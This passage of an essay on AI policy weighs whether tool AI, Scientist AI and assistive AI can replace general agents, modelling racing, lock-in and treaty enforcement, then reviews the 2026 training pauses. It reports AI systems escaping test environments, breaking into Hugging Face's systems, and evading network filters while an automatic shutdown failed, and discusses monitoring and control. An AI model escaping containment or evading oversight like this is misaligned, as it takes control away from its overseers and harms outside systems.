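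Scientist AI is also at an early stage. The July 2026 paper lists what the labelling step must achieve but gives no finished method. Later that month Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and testing the core components at scale.

### AI that assists people

Drago's assistive AI, which Acemoglu, Johnson and fellow economist David Autor call pro-worker AI, mainly addresses the loss of work, while the other three candidates mainly address the loss of control.

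Drago hopes people can stay competitive because they have knowledge that general models lack. His company is trying to build models that each learn from one person's data and work only for that person. A plumber's model might contain data on which local houses have old pipes and which customers pay late. This could let the plumber keep the income from that knowledge, but the model would also complete tasks and trade information on its own. Drago expects an economy with billions of these agents. His proposal therefore changes who owns and benefits from agents, but does much less to help people control them.

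Assistive tools that don't act by themselves take up a worker's time. In *The Directions of Technical Change*, Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026) use a mathematical model to show when a tool is worth this time. An hour spent instructing the AI and checking its work must produce more than the worker could have produced alone in that hour. Even then, the tool may not be worth using, since a programmer gains little from AI that writes excellent documentation if nobody needs more documentation. Once a tool is good enough to be worth using, the worker at first uses it for part of the day. If it improves further, the best choice may be to spend the whole day supervising it.

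This supports Drago's view that assistance can last for some time, because partial use is a stable choice in the model. But the model assumes that AI always needs supervision, so it doesn't cover the case where an employer can buy a system that needs almost none.

Barnett and colleagues' example of the assisted cleaner and the robot concerns that later situation. Suppose a cleaner earns $20 an hour and cleans two rooms an hour, so each room costs $10. Better tools let the cleaner do four rooms an hour, which cuts the cost to $5. A robot cleans a room for $2. A hotel with 200 rooms to clean each day would save $600 a day by using robots instead of assisted cleaners. A government that wanted to keep the cleaners would have to pay the hotel $3 a room, or about $220,000 a year.

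Such a subsidy, unlike the one for solar panels, has no clear end point. Panels became cheaper until they could compete, but engineers can't remove an assisted worker's wage. To match the robot, the cleaner would have to do ten rooms an hour, and at that rate would be doing little of the cleaning.

The example is a much weaker argument against Tool AI. A cleaning robot can work alone without any ability in finance, chemistry or computer networks. It is autonomous but not general, so Aguirre's definition allows it. The hotel could replace all its cleaners without anyone building the kind of system he wants to rule out.

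### Why tools may turn into agents

In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that agent AIs will outcompete tool AIs because they are better at acting and also become more intelligent.

The argument about acting starts from the time that people take. If a person accounts for half the time of a process, no improvement in the rest can make it more than twice as fast. Suppose people keep a share h of the original work and AI does the rest s times as fast. An agent that did everything s times as fast would then be faster than the people and AI together by a factor of

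1 + h(s − 1)

| Share of the work people keep | Agent's advantage if AI is 10 times as fast as people | Agent's advantage if AI is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 times | About 50 times |
| 10% | 1.9 times | About 11 times |
| 1% | 1.1 times | 2 times |

Keeping people involved therefore becomes a greater disadvantage as AI improves, whereas solar panels became cheaper over time. Drexler's plan to leave only strategic decisions to people belongs in the bottom row, where the difference is smallest. Many buyers would accept a process that takes twice as long if it were clearly safer, though a trading firm would not.

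People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later the computer suggested the moves and the person picked among them. Branwen writes that from about 2007, human errors, including slips with the mouse, increasingly decided games. A person who can no longer judge the computer's choices also provides little safety.

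On intelligence, Branwen argues that learning itself involves decisions. A system learns more from the same effort if it can choose which examples to study, how long to think about a problem and what experiment to try next. He adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool.

This is a good reason to expect agents to be more capable, but it does not show that all of these choices are dangerous. Choosing which part of a sentence to concentrate on is very different from choosing which company's computers to break into. Scientist AI would make choices of the harmless kind, with one part suggesting possible explanations and the predictor weighing them before it answers. LawZero gives up training on results in the world, which may be a large sacrifice. Since about 2024, AI companies have made some of their biggest gains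 by rewarding models for solving problems, although many of those rewards were for correct answers in mathematics and programming, which need not involve the outside world.

Some writers also doubt that a tool AI would remain a tool. *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking one for the best plan to reach a goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it carry out the work. The owner could refuse, but would give up the best plan each time. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers can't simply decide to have docile tools. It predicts that AI will behave more like an agent as companies train it to be more effective. Its example is o1, an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to repair a broken test.

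Branwen acknowledges that laws, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together could slow or stop the use of agents. But the pressure he describes would remain, so people would have to keep these restraints in place indefinitely.

### How much agents save

Agents save an employer less money if somebody has to check their work. Suppose a job costs $100 when a person does it and $5 when an agent does it, checking the agent's work costs $20, and a person must redo every job the agent gets wrong. If the agent fails 40 per cent of the time, the average cost is 5 + 20 + 40 = $65. If it fails 10 per cent of the time, the average cost falls to $35, more than half of which goes to checking. Employers are therefore more tempted to drop the check as the agent improves.

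Drago said in October 2025 that assistive tools were more useful than agents, which he described as still stumbling. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the assistive tools' advantage was probably temporary, at least for work done entirely on a computer.

The extra cost of a different kind of AI, such as Scientist AI, will stay unknown until somebody has trained one at full scale.

### One drug and one occupation

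Safer systems look strong in drug discovery. AlphaFold can help chemists see the shape of the protein they want to block, and other specialised programs can suggest molecules that might fit. LawZero (2025) lists drug discovery among the fields that Scientist AI could help. Drexler chose biomedical research as his test case. He describes separate systems for modelling cells, planning experiments and comparing proposals, with people deciding on funding, animal experiments and treatment. The law often requires human oversight of these decisions, so an agent that could work without it would have less of an advantage here than in other fields.

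Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, five in the laboratory and seven for human trials and approval. Specialised tools that cut the laboratory work to one year would bring the total to eight. Agents might also save two years of planning, recruitment and paperwork during the trials, for a total of six, but they can't make a patient's illness run its course faster. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a tool that predicted failures better might save more than an agent that did the paperwork.

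Critics of this approach reply that medicine needs much more than discoveries. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because these also depended on other industries, such as plants that make liquid helium. The critics expect general digital workers to do far more for health than AlphaFold, because such workers could speed up all these industries at once. They add that the same usefulness makes these workers dangerous, so nobody can remove the danger and keep all of the benefit. This is a strong argument about medical progress as a whole, and Aguirre largely concedes it by admitting that cures would come later. The argument is weaker for a single drug, since the factories, hospitals and regulators that a new pill needs already exist.

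A programmer's whole job is harder to cover with specialised tools. Programmers write code, find errors, review one another's work and write documentation, and specialised tools exist for each task. Suppose these tasks take 60 per cent of the week and the tools make them five times as fast. The other 40 per cent, spent working out what a customer wants, deciding what to do next and dealing with surprises, takes as long as before. The same work then takes 52 per cent of the week, so the programmer is about 1.9 times as productive. An agent that did everything at the higher speed, with a person spending 5 per cent of the week supervising it, would make the programmer four times as productive.

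The difference comes almost entirely from the work between the tasks. A company could add a program to Drexler's services that reads the customer's messages, chooses which service to use next and corrects the plan when something breaks. This program would close most of the gap, but it would be doing the work of an agent. It would also need access to the company's files and live systems, where an agent could do damage.

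### Which candidates are substitutes

| Candidate | Share of agents' work it could do | Extra cost compared with agents | Whether it stays safe as it improves | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised systems | Single uses | Often none | Mostly, though some uses are dangerous in themselves | In wide use |
| Bounded services and Tool AI | Most, in principle | Small if people keep only strategic decisions | Only if somebody enforces a limit | Parts exist, alongside agents |
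| Scientist AI | Prediction and checking | Unknown | Yes, if the assumptions of the proof hold | Theory and early development |
| Assistive AI | Most jobs, with a person in each | Grows as agents improve | Only while people really supervise it | In wide use |

Specialised AI systems are substitutes for general ones where they exist. A laboratory that wants to know a protein's shape has no reason to prefer a general agent, so nobody has to forbid it from using one. But no collection of specialised systems can yet replace a general worker.

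Services and Tool AI are the nearest thing to a substitute for the whole range of advanced AI. Unlike solar power, they are not something buyers would settle on by themselves. The step from good tools to an agent is short and profitable, so a law would have to stop companies from taking it. Without that law, services are a stage on the way to agents. Drexler thinks it would still matter that services came first, because people could use powerful services for advice and security before they had to deal with powerful agents.

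Scientist AI and assistive AI also change the order in which kinds of AI are developed more than which kinds are eventually developed. Scientist AI would help most if LawZero finished it before companies built agents that people can't control, since it could then check what those agents do. Assistive AI keeps workers' labour valuable for more years, and perhaps gives them a stake in what comes later.

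Barnett and colleagues are probably right that no foreseeable technology would displace general agents in an open market. They are wrong to treat this as decisive, because partial substitutes reduce the sacrifice that restraint requires. If tools could provide 80 per cent of the benefit of agents, a country that banned general agents would give up only the remaining 20 per cent.

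## How timing, rivals and control points decide whether steering holds

When a technology has no full substitute, steering it depends on how early people act, what their rivals do, and whether anyone controls something every developer needs. A country may refuse to give up even a fifth of the technology's benefit if it expects a rival to take the full benefit. In 2026, AI companies and governments tested these conditions with pauses, pledges and talks.

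### Acting before the harm is clear

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can change a young technology cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and households have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

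Lead in petrol fits this pattern fairly well. In 1925 some American doctors warned that it would poison people, but nobody could show how much harm the exhaust would do. The US government began to phase it out in the 1970s, when carmakers had already designed most engines for it, and the phase-out took over twenty years. But people are not always completely ignorant of the harm early on, since the doctors had good reason to worry long before there was proof.

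Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to reverse, so that a mistake does less harm once people discover it. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. A company can withdraw an AI model that proves dangerous if the model runs only on the company's own computers, but not after publishing it for anyone to download.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how quickly the cheap period can end. In his model, technologies A and B compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. Each earlier buyer also makes a technology more useful, perhaps because more people know how to repair it. With simple numbers in place of Arthur's letters, a buyer who prefers A compares

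value of A = 3 + number of earlier A buyers

value of B = number of earlier B buyers

A buyer who prefers B adds the 3 to B instead.

Suppose the first eight buyers prefer A, B, A, A, B, A, A and A. Each buys their favourite, so A has six buyers and B has two. If the ninth buyer prefers B, A is worth 6 to them and B is worth 2 + 3 = 5, so they buy A. Every later buyer also buys A, although half of them prefer B.

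A lead of four buyers settles the contest, and one technology reaches that lead after 16 buyers on average. If a government buys the first two units of B, B's chance of winning rises from 50 to 75 per cent. The same purchase achieves little later. The cost of persuading one buyer who prefers A to take B rises from 3 at the start to 13 when A leads by ten, and to 103 when A leads by a hundred.

Arthur thought something like this had happened with nuclear reactors. The US Navy chose reactors cooled by ordinary water for its submarines, and the same type then became standard in power stations, partly because engineers already had experience with it. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that inferior technologies often persist this way, because somebody can usually make money by moving people to a much better product. They may be right when the product is better for the buyer.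 But nobody can make that profit from a safer design that mainly protects people other than the buyer, so a bad early choice could last much longer.

### When it pays to adopt slowly

A society can act early on a technology without refusing it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how fast a society should adopt a new technology. In their model, the technology makes many sectors more productive, but people don't know at first whether it can cause a disaster. If it can, the disaster comes at a random time, so each year without one makes people more confident that the technology is safe. The damage grows with the technology's productivity in the sectors that use it, and some of those sectors can't go back to the old technology after a disaster.

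Suppose the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 10 per cent, and after ten to about 5 per cent. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage, or where firms can easily switch back, should go first.

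Acemoglu and Lensman also found that it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster, if the damage is proportional to the productivity gains. A sector that can't switch back suffers damage that keeps growing. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, damage that starts at $1 billion a year is equivalent to a loss of $25 billion today if it grows by 1 per cent a year, and $50 billion if it grows by 3 per cent.

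Firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all the damage it causes. Taxing its use helps, but a single tax rate for every sector is generally not enough because the risks differ between sectors.

This is a strong argument against the common view that a fast-moving technology calls for fast adoption. But it applies only to a single society with no rivals, and to using a technology rather than inventing it. It also assumes that people learn something relevant while they wait. Ten years without incident from weak AI systems would be poor evidence that a much stronger one is safe.

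### How racing reduces caution

Rivals can make a slow start impossible. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). Each team has some level of ability and chooses how careful to be. Suppose that both lie between 0 and 1 and count equally. The team with the highest score wins:

score = ability − caution

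The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's caution, so a winner with caution of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader chooses

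caution = lead / e (but never more than 1)

At e = 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead of the next team can therefore be sure of staying ahead only if its caution is at most 0.2. If the leader were any more careful, the second team could win by being slightly less careful, and would prefer that to losing. At e = 0.5, the limit is 0.4.

The table gives the average chance of disaster when abilities are random and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

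| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the two leading teams are usually closer together. The race is safer when teams are less hostile to one another, because each then minds less if it loses to a careful rival.

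Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that knowledge increases the danger. In these examples, most of the increase comes from teams learning their own ability. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and stronger teams must then take more risks to stay ahead. Learning about rivals makes no difference at e = 1, but at e = 0.5 it reduces the danger because a team that knows it is far ahead can be more careful. Publishing test results could therefore help or harm, depending on how close the race is and how much the teams dislike one another.

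The teams in the model can't make agreements, and they know exactly how dangerous their own behaviour is. Real developers can talk to one another, which could make them safer. They may also wrongly believe that their systems are safe, which would make the race more dangerous than the table suggests.

### When an agreement survives

An agreement to slow down would let every team be more careful without losing its place. The difficulty is that each of them could gain by secretly continuing. If a cheat keeps the gain even when caught, keeping the agreement pays as long as

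p × L > G

A company has a financial reason to keep an agreement when the gain from breaking it is less than the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss. Suppose a secret training run is worth $10 billion to a company. If inspectors would find half of such runs, the penalty must be more than $20 billion. If they would find only a tenth, it must be more than $100 billion, which few companies could pay. Better inspection is then the only practical way to make the agreement hold.

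L includes both fines and the loss of rivals' restraint, because rivals start racing again when a country breaks an agreement. That threat works well if the rivals can still catch up. But if the first country to build very powerful AI gains an overwhelming advantage, it may be able to ignore any penalty, so inspectors would have to find the project before it succeeded.

The longer a secret project takes, the more likely inspectors are to find it. If they have a 30 per cent chance of finding it in any month, they will catch a six-month project 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7^6) but a two-month project only about half the time. Anything that speeds up AI development therefore makes an agreement harder to enforce.

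A government that is willing to keep an agreement may still break it out of fear if it believes the other side already has. Inspection helps by letting a government prove that it is complying.

### Inputs that few people control

Inspection is easiest when a technology depends on something scarce. Training the most capable AI models takes at least tens of thousands of advanced chips, and the data centres that hold them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Only a few companies can make such chips, and they all depend on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon.

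The United States has used this control point since 2018, when it pressed ASML to restrict sales to China. People who work in chip manufacturing told Nielsen that ASML's lead is surprisingly hard to copy, but they gave different explanations for it. He thinks a rival might need well over a decade, perhaps several decades, to catch up. The differing explanations make it hard to predict how long the lead will last.

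A control point can partly make up for the lack of a substitute. A government doesn't have to persuade millions of users to give anything up if it can persuade one supplier not to sell. A control point also makes cheating easier to detect, since officials can count large machines and track where chips go. Strong encryption had no control point, because anyone with a computer could copy the software.

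Chips can still reach Chinese firms through other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the US government tightened its rules on 16 November 2026 because Chinese firms could rent American chips in data centres abroad. Shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. China threatened countermeasures. Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the best.

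These controls help the United States stay ahead of China, but they don't slow American companies, which can still buy as many chips as they can afford. A longer lead could give those companies room to be careful, as in the race model, but only if they choose to use it for that. The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own machines, which would eventually end ASML's monopoly.

Better algorithms weaken the control point even if nobody copies the machines. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, if a treaty limited training runs to a hundredth of the computing power that would produce a dangerous model today, a developer could train that model within the limit after about four and a half years. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would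 then have to watch more and more companies and universities.

Open models are a second way around limits on chips. Training a model takes a huge cluster of chips, but anyone who downloads a finished model can run it with far fewer. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has encouraged countries to use open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Developers can also train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one (distillation). Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants measures against unauthorised distillation as well as limits on chips.

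Control over computing power is therefore likely to buy years rather than decades.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several attempts to slow AI development followed.

| Step | What it held up | For how long | What rivals did | What the time was for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
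| OpenAI's August pause | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | Anthropic paused some riskier training that summer, after incidents of its own | Security, monitoring and alignment research |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | No matching pause | Finding and closing routes to the internet |
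| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release planned for October | Still on hold on 18 November | No matching delay | Meeting its own safety standards |
| Anthropic's delay | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No matching delay by early December | Security and alignment |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the August pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early signs that its model Astra might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety work.

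The September pause followed a smaller incident. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that a model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog when, on 20 September, it used a gap in the network filters to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

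OpenAI seems to have used the pause well. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company set its own AI agents to look for ways out of its training systems, and that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a connection. OpenAI repaired the software, tightened network security and decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. However, UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* notes that on 23 October the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new weaknesses.

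By November OpenAI had made slower releases part of its normal procedure. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it says it now requires a safety case (a documented argument that a model is safe enough) and stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. It accepts that these requirements delay new models.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest AI model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is too slow. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. The company had also fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems.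 But it kept doing smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the delay.

Six weeks is short compared with the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September, but less so compared with the leads between companies. He says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China, and perhaps half of a three-month lead over an American rival. METR estimates that Anthropic improves its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago, so a six-week delay now means losing about as much progress as a twelve-week delay did then.

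No rival announced a similar delay. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass people, but did not postpone a training run as Anthropic had. Google had released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### Whether anyone can check a pause

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic also kept selling new products, releasing models on 22 September and 9 November. The objection is largely fair, though the post mentions some outside evidence. Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before its shares went on sale, and a false statement in a document for investors can bring legal trouble.

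The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is little evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Much of the work also served the company's own interests, since it would lose its lead to a rival if a model were stolen. The pauses are therefore good evidence that companies will give up some weeks to repair serious faults, but much weaker evidence that they will hold back when doing so threatens their position.

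In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should slow down so that safety work can keep up. His main answer to the problem of checking is for each company to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

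The essay itself delayed nothing, but rivals responded. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. Evaluators raise p in the inequality above because they can see whether a company has stopped training. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the companies have not given evaluators access to everything employees can see, partly to protect trade secrets. This is a real conflict because evaluators need to inspect the same methods that competitors would most like to know.

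Evaluators can't impose penalties, so Amodei now wants a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for one, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make future models more capable, and Amodei would like Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

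If each model takes 120 days to help build the next, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 12 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens it by 50 to 75 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because the previous model can keep working during the wait. Companies would also have to decide which research counts as safety work, since Anthropic exempts it from the wait.

### What governments agreed

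Governments could supply the missing penalty, but in 2026 they mostly chose not to. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and delays no model. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors may catch a company that breaks its promises, but the accord includes no legal penalty, so the company would mainly face bad publicity.

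Neither Washington nor Beijing welcomed Amodei's call for a slower pace. The blogger Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump replied "whoever wins AI wins" and Beijing dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Beijing's suspicion is understandable, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, and a country has little reason to sign an agreement that it expects to preserve its rival's lead.

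Even so, the two governments agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would warn each other of serious incidents and expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

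None of this slows either country's AI development, and on the same day in Shenzhen Trump said he would not allow anything to "control or stifle" the technology. But shared testing methods could be useful later, because countries can't check compliance with a limit on dangerous models until they agree on how to recognise such models.

People who want a slower pace disagree about whether the United States can wait for China. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI is infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build it first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If China insisted on racing, he would resume, but only as fast as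 necessary to avoid losing.

The disagreement is largely about how much time safety work needs. If a few months are enough, American companies could give up part of their lead to do it, provided they all did so. If it takes five years, a lead of six to twelve months covers at most a fifth of the time, and the rest depends on an agreement with China that both sides can check.
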